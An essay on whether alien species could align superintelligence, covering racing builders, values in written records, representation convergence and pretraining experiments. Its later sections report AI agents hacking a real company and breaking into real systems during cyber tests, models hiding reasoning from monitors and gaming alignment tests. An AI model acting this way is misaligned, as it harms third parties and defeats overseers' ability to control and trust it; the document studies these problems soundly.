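A species that cared about three things could list them more reliably than one that cared about three hundred. This matters because an incomplete proxy does more harm the more irreplaceable things it leaves out. The species with fewer wants could also check more easily whether its machine was delivering them. But a machine trained on examples of those three things might still learn a different goal, as the pebble-sorters' machine could.

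Uniformity is more complicated, because members of a species can have the same kind of want and still want incompatible things. Every worker bee puts her own sons first, so the workers' values are identical in form but conflict because each favours different sons. Clones who cared about their whole lineage would agree, because "my family" would mean the same family to all of them, but if each clone cared only about itself, their values would conflict as the bees' do.

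Even close relatives may not be equally generous. *Genetic polymorphisms between altruism and selfishness close to the Hamilton threshold* examined what happens when the benefit of helping, multiplied by relatedness (rb), is only slightly greater than the helper's loss (c). Genes for helping sometimes spread only partway, leaving a stable mixture in which genes for selfishness could make up about half the total. A species might therefore have to decide, as humans do, how much weight its machine should give to its less generous members.

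Agreement on values also matters less for avoiding the worst outcomes than for achieving the best ones. *Human Values Are Contingent* points out that people who disagree about nearly everything would mostly still press a button to stop all life on Earth from dying. They don't need a shared moral philosophy to want a machine that leaves them alive, and building even that is the hard part. A species with more uniform values would have the advantage later, when it could direct a machine and had to decide what to do with it.

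If such a species succeeded, the result could still be terrible for anyone whose interests the machine's makers did not share, which might include members of the species itself. If Darwin's bees counted only the workers' wishes, an aligned machine would help the workers kill their brothers more efficiently, and the brothers could object only that their own wishes had not been counted. Dale and Saad treat the question of whose preferences to include as part of choosing the target, and a species could answer it in a way that suited those already in charge.

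Outsiders would have even less protection. A machine that faithfully served Wilson's termites might fill other planets with warm, dark soil. If the termites felt nothing for creatures outside the colony, the machine would have no reason to spare those living on these planets unless they could defend themselves or had something to trade. Humans in its path would gain nothing from the termites' success at alignment, and might have been safer if the machine had failed harmlessly, for example by switching itself off.

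## What would make a species better or worse placed to succeed

Nate Soares guessed in 2022 that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He called the number a wild guess and said he had little argument for it. He had a general sense that the problem is "hard but not that hard", and he supposed that a fair number of species are cleverer than humans, think more coherently or coordinate better by the time they reach our level of technology. He was inclined to guess lower than a third, but humans, the only such species anyone has observed, seemed to him determined to destroy themselves.

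The closest thing to an argument in Soares's essay is that a species could be better equipped than we are in several separate ways. Suppose that five traits could help, and that a typical species has a 20 per cent chance of having each one. If any one trait is enough, about 67 per cent of species succeed (1 − 0.8⁵), which happens to match his guess. If a species needs all five, only about 3 in 10,000 succeed. His optimism therefore depends on whether one strength can make up for the lack of the others.

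Soares also thinks any species has a strong interest in handling the problem well, but humans show that such an interest can achieve little. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online written discussion, the philosopher Will MacAskill noted that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. He reasoned that Americans as a whole should therefore be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them, but he did not expect anyone to spend that much. Two other participants doubted that the $10 million figure means much at this scale, since officials use it to compare small safety measures. Even if they are right, a species whose members all want to survive may still fail to pay for the precautions.

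A species could also succeed by luck. One commenter under Soares's essay imagined an alien that wants only to fill the universe with computing machinery. It builds a machine whose goal turns out to be calculating pi, and the machine fills the universe with computers to do so. This kind of luck helps only a species that happens to want what a badly aimed machine would produce anyway.

### Rival builders and a single mind

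Soares expects a hive mind to have an easier time because it wouldn't need to rush. Builders usually rush because they have rivals, and rivals add danger even if nobody hurries. Suppose that each builder has a 5 per cent chance of cutting a fatal corner, meaning that it skips some precaution and everyone dies. Then:

chance that at least one of n builders cuts a fatal corner = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each builder independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing to align its superintelligence, the chance that at least one of twenty fails is 64 per cent. For twenty builders to be as safe as one, each would have to reduce its own chance of failure to about a quarter of 1 per cent. Competition would probably raise it instead, and if it rose to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one failure would be 88 per cent.

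The calculation assumes that the builders' mistakes are independent. If all twenty used the same methods and made the same mistakes, they would mostly succeed or fail together, and the total risk would fall towards 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that one builder's success does nothing to stop the rest. Soares hopes that whoever first gets a powerful machine under control will use it to keep others from building dangerous ones. If the first success always stopped the others, only the first builder would matter and the risk would be 5 per cent. If each success had an even chance of ending the race, the risk would be about 9.5 per cent. However, the builder who ended the race would then have great power over all the others.

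A single mind avoids the race but has no independent critics. Suppose that half of all first designs contain a fatal flaw, and that anyone who checks a design misses the flaw one time in ten. A builder who checks its own work then has the same 5 per cent risk as before. A hive mind could assign a thousand of its bodies to check the design again, but if they all think alike, the risk stays at 5 per cent. Separate builders can do better if they let outsiders look:

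| Arrangement | Chance of at least one fatal design |
|---|---|
| One mind, checking itself any number of times | 5% |
| Twenty builders, each checking only its own work | 64% |
| Twenty builders, each with one outside reviewer | 9.5% |
| Twenty builders, each with two outside reviewers | 1% |

The numbers are invented, and real reviewers who learned from the same textbooks would miss many of the same flaws. But the example shows that a species with many builders can be much safer or much more dangerous than a hive mind, depending on whether the builders open their designs to critics and act on the criticism, which rivals seldom want to do.

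A species could also reduce the number of builders by force. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Maxime Riché quotes an exchange in which Simon Knutsson suggests that any species able to colonise space would have had to learn to cooperate. Brian Tomasik replies that it might have curbed its infighting through authoritarian rule, or through a strong loyalty that does not extend to outsiders. A dictatorship has one builder, but its engineers may be afraid to report a flaw, so it could lack critics without having a hive mind's unity of purpose.

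A planet might also have more than one hive. Ants within a colony are closely related, but colonies often fight their neighbours. An intelligent hive mind could also have rivals, and so have as much reason as any human company to rush to build a superintelligence.

### Lifespan and the price of waiting

Even builders without rivals may hurry because they expect to die. Imagine someone with T years to live who cares only about her own life. A well-aligned superintelligence would make each of her remaining years three times as good, and a misaligned one would kill everyone immediately. The chance of misalignment, q, is 30 per cent today and halves with every fifty years of research. If her species waits D years before building the machine, the value she can expect, counted in ordinary years, is

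D + 3 × (1 − q) × (T − D)

A person with fifty years left does best if her species builds a superintelligence today, which gives her an expected 105 years. If it waits until she dies, she gets only the fifty. If she has 5,000 years left, building today gives her an expected 10,500, but waiting about 245 years gives nearly 14,400, because by then the risk has fallen to 1 per cent. The short-lived person therefore accepts thirty times as much risk, even though she is no more reckless or less intelligent.

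People who care about their descendants have a reason to wait beyond their own lifetimes to build a superintelligence. This reason might be especially strong in a clonal species, where relatedness does not decline with each generation. In a long-lived species, a mistaken scientist could keep an influential post for a thousand years, with fewer newcomers to disagree.

A species as a whole would lose almost nothing by waiting a few centuries. A commenter under Soares's essay pointed out that a five-hundred-year pause would barely reduce the share of the universe that humans could reach. Soares thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away, and light would need more than 200,000 times the length of the pause to cross that distance. The pressure to hurry comes from neighbours on the same planet and from individuals' short lives, and hardly at all from other civilisations.

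Much longer delays could be dangerous. Riché speculates that a species that took ten or a hundred times as long as humans to develop might lose some of the intelligence it needed. Human brains, for example, have plausibly shrunk since farming began. Pollution could also damage the minds of such a species, and a long peace could let its culture drift away from the habits that kept it productive. He considers many of these effects weak or uncertain. They give little reason to worry about a delay of 245 years, unless some other disaster is likely in the meantime.

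### Reading one another's intentions

Rivals can agree to wait, but each must believe that the others are keeping the agreement. Suppose that a state would gain g by building a superintelligence in secret and would lose L if the others caught it. If they would catch it with probability d, it does better to keep the agreement whenever

d > g / (g + L)

When the gain and the loss are equal, a better than even chance of getting caught is enough to deter someone. When the gain is ten times the loss, the chance must be above 91 per cent. Someone who expects a superintelligence to give its owner control of the world will think the gain is enormous, so deterring them may require nearly perfect detection.

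Humans use inspectors and satellites to try to check that agreements are being kept. A species whose members could not hide their intentions, perhaps because their skin changed colour when they lied, might be able to make verifiable agreements from its earliest history. It could still have trouble if only a few members knew about a secret project and they never met outsiders.

This ability would not work on machines, because a computer would not change colour when it lied, and one that had studied its makers could display whatever colour they trusted. The species might also have had little practice with deception, whereas humans deceive one another often and know that a friendly manner proves little. Riché argues that any civilisation has to delegate work to members who know more about it than their employers do, and that this favours norms of honesty, monitoring and accountability. If so,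 a species that could see dishonesty directly would have less need to develop such norms. It might never have invented audits or surprise inspections, which are closer to what the makers of a superintelligence would need than mind-reading is.

Complete access to one another's intentions could help a species with the politics of alignment but hurt it with the engineering. Both effects are guesses, since no known animal has such access.

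### Ability when the machine is built

A more intelligent species seems better placed, but its intelligence speeds up learning to build a superintelligence as well as learning to align one. This shortens the time it has to hold back from building, but doesn't remove the need to hold back. Suppose one species needs thirty years to learn to build a superintelligence and sixty to learn to align it, so it has to hold back for thirty years. A species that thinks twice as fast needs fifteen years and thirty, so it has to hold back for fifteen.

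Soares mentions coherence as well as intelligence. Coherence may help because makers who do not want contradictory things can give clearer instructions, and they may notice sooner when a machine's behaviour does not match them.

Species may also differ less in ability than one would expect. If species start building as soon as any of their members are clever enough, most will build their first superintelligence when they are barely able to. A species would gain a large advantage only if it became much cleverer before it built one. The commenter who proposed the five-hundred-year pause thought that humans could raise their intelligence by a few points each generation, since IQ scores rose during the twentieth century. At three points a generation, twenty generations would add sixty points, about the difference between an average person and the cleverest person in thirty thousand. But better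 living conditions probably caused most of the earlier rise, and scores have since fallen in some countries, so we can't count on such gains continuing for centuries.

### Practice with earlier dangers

A species may invent other things that could destroy it, such as nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, before it can build a superintelligence. Riché suggests that these dangers filter out species that fight often, cooperate badly or take little care over security. The survivors would then be more careful on average than all the species that faced these dangers.

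However, the filter could be weak. Suppose that half of all species are careful and have a 90 per cent chance of surviving their nuclear age, while the other half are careless and have a 60 per cent chance. Careful species would then make up 60 per cent of the survivors, compared with 50 per cent of the original group. A species could infer only a little about how careful it was from having survived, and a careless one might conclude that its methods worked.

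Experience with one dangerous technology can also mislead a species about the next. A nuclear weapon requires rare material and large factories, so a few governments can watch for it. AI is software, which Soares thinks makes its spread much harder to prevent. A species that had learned to control nuclear weapons by guarding uranium would need another method for software, which anyone could copy.

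Some of the experience should still transfer, because misalignment is only part of what makes a superintelligence dangerous. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that superintelligence is fundamentally dangerous because it gives people power and lowers the barriers to creating dangerous technologies. If twenty states each built a machine that obeyed them perfectly, one could use its machine to design a plague. Nielsen also thinks much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A species that had already learned to control dangerous knowledge would have an advantage that success at alignment alone would not provide.

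### Three imagined species

In one imaginary technological species, every member of a colony is a clone. In a second, individuals live alone for most of their lives and die at about ten years old. In a third, they live for a thousand years in groups that raise their young together. The table labels a claim "inferred" if it follows from the arithmetic above, kinship theory or animal experiments, and "guessed" otherwise.

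| Trait | Clonal colonies | Solitary and short-lived | Long-lived with shared child care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent builders | Probably one in each colony (inferred); number of colonies unknown | Many small ones (guessed) | A moderate number of groups, some of them rivals (guessed) |
| Patience | High, if they care about their descendants as kinship would allow (inferred) | Low, unless they care greatly about their young (inferred) | High (inferred) |
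| Reading intentions | Easy inside the colony, poor outside it (guessed) | Poor (guessed) | Good with companions, uncertain with strangers (guessed) |
| Ability when building | High at shared tasks, with shared blind spots (inferred) | High in individuals, but little time to train (guessed) | Deep expertise, slow to change its mind (guessed) |
| Earlier dangers | Practice only if colonies have fought (guessed) | Lessons easily lost between generations (inferred) | People who remember the last disaster are still in charge (inferred) |

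The third species looks best placed, mainly because it has time and a variety of critics. In primates and crows, shared child care goes with generosity, which might make members more willing to help one another check designs. But a rival research group might well consist of strangers, and the generosity might not extend to them.

The clonal species is harder to judge. If there were only one colony on the planet, it could take as long as it liked, and the main danger would be a flaw that no member could notice. If there were a hundred hostile colonies, the species would have the disadvantages of both a race and uniform thinking. It could try to create its own critics by raising some members in isolation, on different books and different problems, though nobody knows how differently identical brains would come to think.

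The solitary species looks worst placed, since it has many builders, little time and poor ways of checking promises. It might make up for some of this by keeping excellent written records. It may also be the least likely of the three to exist, because animals that rarely meet have few chances to teach one another.

### Whether the builders end up alike

Riché doubts that differences of this kind would still be large by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. He set out his argument in *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, which he posted in March 2025 during the *Existential Choices Debate Week* of an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He is concerned with the "shapers" of a space-faring civilisation, the smallest group whose characteristics provide most of what one would need to predict its effect on the universe. On Earth, he thinks,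 they might be the ten most influential people in AI if power is concentrated, or the top ten thousand if it isn't. They are the winners of a series of seven races, and in each race those who get ahead early tend to shut out the rest:

1. Kinds of life. Whichever chemistry produces space-faring civilisations fastest will claim most of the available resources. Riché expects this to be life based on carbon and water, because carbon forms bonds that are stable but not too stable and water is a good solvent.
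2. Planets. A small planet loses its air and cools too fast to keep the moving crust that recycles nutrients. A very large one may have air too thick for sunlight and gravity too strong for big animals.
3. Species. The first intelligent species takes over the best habitats and prevents others from developing. It probably lives on land, eats animals, has limbs that can grasp, and is unusually good at learning from others.
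4. Regions. Places with early farming, plenty of energy and good waterways gain larger populations and more trade.
5. States. Those that value science and economic freedom become richer and better armed.
6. Companies. Firms that sell digital products to huge numbers of customers gain the money, skills and computers to build AI.
7. Individuals. The people who end up with influence over the first superintelligence are likely to be ambitious, highly able and wealthy.

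Evolution and economics may add to the effect by pushing separate species towards similar solutions. Any species needs to avoid starvation and injury, so different species might feel pain and pleasure in response to much the same things, and any large society has to deal with members who enjoy a public good without contributing to it. Disasters such as nuclear war and economic collapse add to the effect too, by removing some kinds of civilisation, though Riché thinks they matter much less than the races.

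He claims only that aliens' shapers would vary less than people usually suppose, not that aliens would have human values. He calls the essay a shallow review, does not estimate how strong any of the races is, and says he has not reviewed the arguments against his view.

One such argument is that the last four races take place within a single species, so they select its most competitive members, who need not resemble the winners on another planet. Suppose that ambition, measured on some scale, averages 100 in one species, with a standard deviation of 15, and 40 in another, with a standard deviation of 5. The most ambitious of a billion members will be about six standard deviations above the average, so the two winners score about 190 and 70. Selection has doubled the difference, from 60 points between the averages to 120 between the winners. In a clonal colony, selection might have almost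 no effect, because there would be hardly any inherited differences to select from.

The later stages also closely resemble human history. Riché gives examples from Earth for most of them, and his account of the companies assumes that AI comes from training larger and larger systems with more computing power. A clonal colony might have no companies or private wealth, and the solitary species might never form states. Biologists can compare many lineages that evolved eyes or wings separately, but historians can compare only human civilisations, and they still disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened. The sequence may describe how humans reached the problem but have little bearing on how other species would.

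The first three races are more persuasive because they select between different kinds of life. They could well rule out a species that never learned to teach its young. But it is unclear how similar the successful species would be. In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen drew on Powell's work to suggest that evolution probably doesn't tend to repeat a technological culture like ours. The few species that succeeded might be much alike if they all needed the same long list of adaptations, but if each succeeded through a different series of accidents, they might have little in common beyond being able to build machines.

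If Riché is right, Soares has less reason for optimism. Every race rewards whoever finishes first, so the shapers would tend to come from hurried groups, even on planets where most of the population was patient. A company could lose everything by waiting two years, even if its species could easily wait five hundred. Soares's hive mind avoids this problem because it has no internal races, but that also makes it the kind of builder that Riché's account fits least well.

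### Whether another civilisation would do as well

Riché asks how similar other civilisations are to ours because the answer affects how much would be lost if humanity died out. In an earlier essay in the series he estimated, on one assumption about how to make decisions, that other civilisations would eventually claim at least 84 per cent of the resources that humans would otherwise have used. If they would also use those resources about as well, preventing human extinction matters less to the far future than people think, and making sure that any civilisation humans create is aligned matters more by comparison. Riché thinks we should expect other civilisations to do about as well as ours unless we have good evidence that humans are unusual.

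Several participants in the symposium discussed the second step. The AI researcher Tyler John found the similarity implausible, because people can influence what humans do in future but not what aliens do, and because the best futures are much better than middling ones. Riché replied that he was comparing how well human and alien civilisations would do on average, not how much control people have over them. John then asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting another civilisation take over. Riché said it would not, because an alien civilisation would have its own chance to align its machines, while humanity would already have lost its chance by releasing a misaligned AI.

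MacAskill, one of Tremlett's guests, had some sympathy with Riché's starting point but thought it was incomplete. Suppose that our civilisation's future is worth V, and that our efforts could raise or lower this. It would then be arbitrary to assume that an alien civilisation's future is also worth V, rather than the higher or the lower figure. MacAskill thought we should compare our prospects with those of a civilisation drawn at random, and that we could reasonably conclude that ours were a good deal better or worse. Riché answered that the problem is small as long as our efforts change the expected value by less than about 1 per cent. But he allowed that the difference could become large for someone choosing the values of the first superintelligence. That is a considerable concession, because his seventh race is about those people.

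A reader of *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, another essay in this debate, objected that the whole approach assumes alien civilisations would do more or less fine. The reply was that the essay is for people who are impartial between species. If they value some things only because humans value them, impartiality requires them to value other things only because aliens value them. By that standard, two civilisations with completely different values could do equally well if they were equally good at alignment. Skill at alignment depends on traits such as patience and openness to critics, and the races Riché describes give little reason to think that every species would have these traits to the same degree.

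## Whether another species could use the methods humans use

Even a patient species with plenty of critics would need some way to give its machines goals. Human developers do this mostly with text, which people have produced in enormous quantities. Another species might have nothing similar. The difficulty of alignment would then depend partly on what its members had written down, and partly on whether a machine could learn in some other way what they cared about.

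### How human developers do it

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers first train a network to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. Pachocki describes two main ways to shape the result. One is to reward the model for actions that fit a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. The other is to use what the model learned in pretraining, for example by adding texts that show good behaviour or by steering the model towards the better-behaved part of what it has learned to imitate.

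The first stage uses far more text than the second. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues built small language models from scratch, using 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) before the shaping began. The shaping then used about 4 billion tokens of example conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse one. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, so the 270,000 choices convey at most about 34 kilobytes, or roughly a dozen pages of print. That could hardly teach a mind what honesty is, but it may be enough to favour honesty in a mind that already has the idea. A language model gets the idea from the pretraining text.

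### What another species would need to have written down

To use the methods humans use, a species would need a symbolic language, a large stored record in that language, and a record that shows what its members value. A technological civilisation has to pass on knowledge, but it might do so largely by apprenticeship. Someone who writes a thousand words a day for fifty years produces about 18 million words, so it would take more than 20,000 such people to write the training text for even the small models in Tice and colleagues' study.

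The third requirement is a written record that shows what the species values. A library of engineering manuals could teach a machine to build bridges without teaching it why anyone wanted them. Humans reveal their values mostly by disagreeing about them, in lawsuits, novels, sermons and letters of complaint. A colony of clones who agreed about everything important might never have written their values down, so those values would be hard to learn from text even though they would be simple to serve.

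The following claims about particular species are guesswork. For a species that communicates by smell, like Wilson's termite scholar, the medium should matter little, because training turns every symbol into numbers. The messages would have to last, though. Its values might be about as easy to convey as ours if the species had learned to record its scents permanently, but there would be nothing to train on if each message faded within the hour.

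A species that talked by changing the pattern of its skin would have trouble recording what it said until it invented cameras, so it might have only a century or two of records, compared with five thousand years of human writing. But developers can train networks on video as well as text. If the patterns showed feelings involuntarily, an hour of video might teach a network more about what the speakers cared about than an hour of reading would, since people choose what to write.

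A species that kept few records would find it harder to convey its values to a machine, because it would have to use feedback to teach the machine the concepts as well as which ones to favour. It could commission the missing text. A planet of millions should be able to supply 20,000 diligent authors, and a long-lived species might accept that the work would take them fifty years. However, people who write to order tend to describe the values they think they ought to have, so the machine could learn a flattering version of the species' values.

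### Building a mind without a record

Makers with no usable record might instead breed a mind by letting digital creatures compete in a virtual world and keeping the cleverest. Nothing in this process would teach the creatures about their makers, so the makers' values would be much harder to convey. The creatures would acquire whatever drives helped them in the virtual world, and they would then have to be taught about the makers' own.

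The makers could try to produce creatures like themselves by recreating their own past in the simulation. But if different brains react differently to the same events, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, each small error in the simulation would change what happened next, and the errors would grow.

Copying a maker's brain would convey values more completely than any other method, and it would not require a written record. As with uploading in general, the risk would begin when someone improved the copy. Brain copying may also become possible too late to help. Humans built capable language models before they could copy a human brain, so another species may not develop the safest method first either. A species with small, simple nervous systems and few books might be able to copy brains before it could build language models.

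### Whether a machine that predicts people comes to care as they do

How much a species would lose by having no record depends on how much the human record helps. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does little to shape a machine's motives. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they argue that an AI trained entirely on synthetic challenges and predicting human text would develop its goals along its own complicated path. Someone who knew only biological arms, by comparison, might expect a robot's arm to need soft skin and a blood supply. Biological arms have these for good reasons, but mostly ones to do with what evolution can easily build. Similarly, a machine could predict what a grieving person will write next without having anything like grief, just as a detective can predict a poisoner's next move without wanting to poison anyone.

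Carlsmith is more hopeful in the essay on human-like motives, partly because language models learn concepts such as honesty early and partly because of how they have behaved. Fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to situations the training did not cover. Up to 2025, when models misbehaved, they mostly did so for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task or playing a different character, and not to pursue some bizarre long-term goal. Carlsmith complains that worried observers count each bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

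Carlsmith's main argument is that human and machine concepts need not match exactly. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout its training. The second AI may still refuse to deceive anyone in the cases that matter, much as an image classifier can recognise cats reliably even though it processes images somewhat differently from humans. Carlsmith thinks small differences are dangerous mainly in a machine that tries to bring about the best possible long-term future, because it pushes its concept to extremes. A machine that only has to reject certain actions has a task closer to image classification.

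If he is right, this is good news for makers with a poor record, whose machine would probably end up with several concepts like schmonesty. But errors in these concepts matter more as the machine considers more plans. Suppose schmonesty wrongly approves one dishonest plan in a thousand. A machine that considers one dishonest plan will almost certainly reject it, but a machine that examines 10,000 of them to find the most profitable will find about ten that pass. Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor" and regards it as one of the two biggest obstacles. He also says it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep a superintelligence from seeking power.

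Tice and colleagues tested part of this dispute by training four versions of a model on text that differed only in its discussion of AI. One version was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The researchers then gave each version thousands of scenarios with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The scenarios came in two sets, and the invented documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

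| Text used in pretraining | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same further training. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples still chose the misaligned action only 9 per cent of the time on the first set, against 34 per cent for the ordinary one. More surprisingly, the model with the bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to correct later.

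The experiment supports Carlsmith in one respect, since text alone changed how the models chose. It does not settle the dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, because the questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do with real power. For other species, the result suggests that the stories about machines in a written record matter, as well as the amount of text. A people that had never imagined a thinking machine would be roughly in the position of the second model, and better off than humans with their existing literature. Any literate species could also add good examples, but this would take the first builders on a planet much more labour, because they would have no language models to help. Tice and colleagues used such models to write nearly 15 million documents for the two versions with additions.

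### Whether any capable learner would form its makers' concepts

A missing record would matter less if every good learner arrived at the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed, is that a wide variety of minds would do so, at least roughly, because of how the physical world is organised. A box of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, but predicting how hard it will push on a piston takes only a few numbers, such as its temperature and volume, because nearly all the other details cancel out. Any mind with limited memory, evolved or artificial, should therefore find temperature a useful concept.

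The hypothesis is more convincing for some concepts than for others. The pebble-sorters are fortunate to care about whether a number is prime, a property any mathematician is likely to discover. Human ideas of fairness or of what is funny depend much more on how humans happen to react. A machine that had to predict humans would still have a reason to form those ideas. But it would need to observe many humans, which it could do most easily through a written record.

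A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that these representations grow more alike as networks improve, even when one network learned from pictures and another from text. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, this happens because the networks are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

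Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent agreement came from the way researchers measured it. Take two networks whose representations are pure noise, and compare them on n inputs with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that runs from 0 for no similarity to 1 for a perfect match. If each representation is a list of d independent numbers, the score should be 0, but it comes out at roughly

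d / (d + n)

With a thousand inputs, that is about 0.09 for lists of 100 numbers, 0.5 for lists of 1,000 and 0.8 for lists of 4,000. Larger networks use longer lists, so they can look more alike without having learned anything in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to match by coincidence.

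To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that one network's representation of a dog might be paired with the other's representation of a bridge, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled data usually gave. Most of the convergence on global measures such as CKA then disappeared, but the networks still agreed about neighbours. If one network places a dog's picture closest to a wolf's, another tends to do the same. Chance can't easily explain this, because two unrelated networks asked for the ten nearest neighbours among 1,001 inputs would agree on only about 1 per cent, however many numbers they use to represent each input. The networks did not agree, though, about how far apart the neighbours were. Two minds could therefore both place flattery next to lying and still differ about how close it is, and honesty differs from schmonesty in this kind of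 way.

Later papers disagree about how to interpret the result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures that survived the correction differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast may not simply be between local and global agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, drew on dozens of vision and language models and thousands of runs of simplified ones, and concluded that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably. If so, another species that trained its machines differently from us might get machines that represent the world differently.

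*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion adjustable numbers and found they agreed on representations but not on reasoning. Untrained models, whose numbers were still random, had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, while trained ones scored only 0.612. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared design, though the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe may also have contributed. It compares the split between representations and reasoning to mammal brains, in which early visual areas detect edges in much the same way across species while the systems that plan and decide vary greatly. Values presumably belong with planning and deciding, so they may vary between species too.

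None of this tests the hypotheses on a truly foreign mind. Humans designed all the networks and supplied the data, so a network that learned from photographs and one that learned from captions may agree because people chose what to photograph and what to mention. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share the common representation, larger and more capable models should match brain recordings better. Testing this on animals would be useful, but a match between human brains and models trained on human text could come from the text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly examined models that predict the effects of actions, as a machine that pursues goals would need to do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that two networks can have similar internal structure without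 representing the same thing.

Even full agreement about concepts would only give the makers something to aim at, because the machine would still have to care about it.

### How well the methods work on Earth

Humans have about the best record one could hope for, and their methods still fail in important ways. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Pachocki considers the incident a failure of generalisation. The agents kept to one limit, against manipulating people into helping them, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. This is the usual weakness of rewarding good behaviour, which relies on the model to extend the lesson to situations that the training left out. Methods that rely on pretraining have a different weakness. If developers then train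 a well-meaning model hard enough on difficult tasks, it can learn to bend its good principles to fit whatever achieves the goal.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left its internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after being wrongly told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, but it did not cover the UK tests,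 and most of the transcripts probably offered no such opportunity. Serious misbehaviour therefore appears to be very rare overall, but it can be common in particular situations, the ones training is least likely to have covered.

Developers can partly make up for weak training by monitoring the machine. Current models work through hard problems in words, and OpenAI has tried not to train those words directly, so that a model gains nothing by hiding its intentions there. Any species with a language could do the same, although a machine built by simulated evolution would at first produce no words to read. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without putting it into words. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring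 well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Measuring the remaining danger is difficult too. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for testing whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only better at the tests.

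Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless argued that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, and that the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They agreed with the company mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe,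 rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training, and no species could rely on that reason once it had built a superintelligence.

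## What an apparently empty sky can tell us

Humans have not finished trying to align a superintelligence, so the best evidence about how often such attempts fail would be the fate of other species that tried earlier. Astronomers have found no sign of any. Some people treat this absence as evidence too, suggesting that perhaps nearly every civilisation that reached our level built a machine that destroyed it.

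### The Great Filter

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) argued that life on Earth spreads wherever it can, and that our descendants might spread to other stars within a million years, a short time in the galaxy's history. A civilisation that did this would visibly change the places it settled, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors. Yet none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced such a civilisation. Hanson concluded that at least one step between dead matter and expanding, lasting life must be extremely improbable, and he called the whole barrier the Great Filter. He listed nine stages, from the right kind of star system, through the first reproducing molecules, complex cells and tool-using animals, to humans today and finally an explosion of colonisation.

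If the improbable steps are behind us, we were lucky and may have a long future, but if they are ahead, almost every civilisation at our stage fails. The easier it was to get this far, the worse our prospects, so Hanson thinks evidence of aliens would probably be bad news. He suspects most of the filter lies in the early biological steps.

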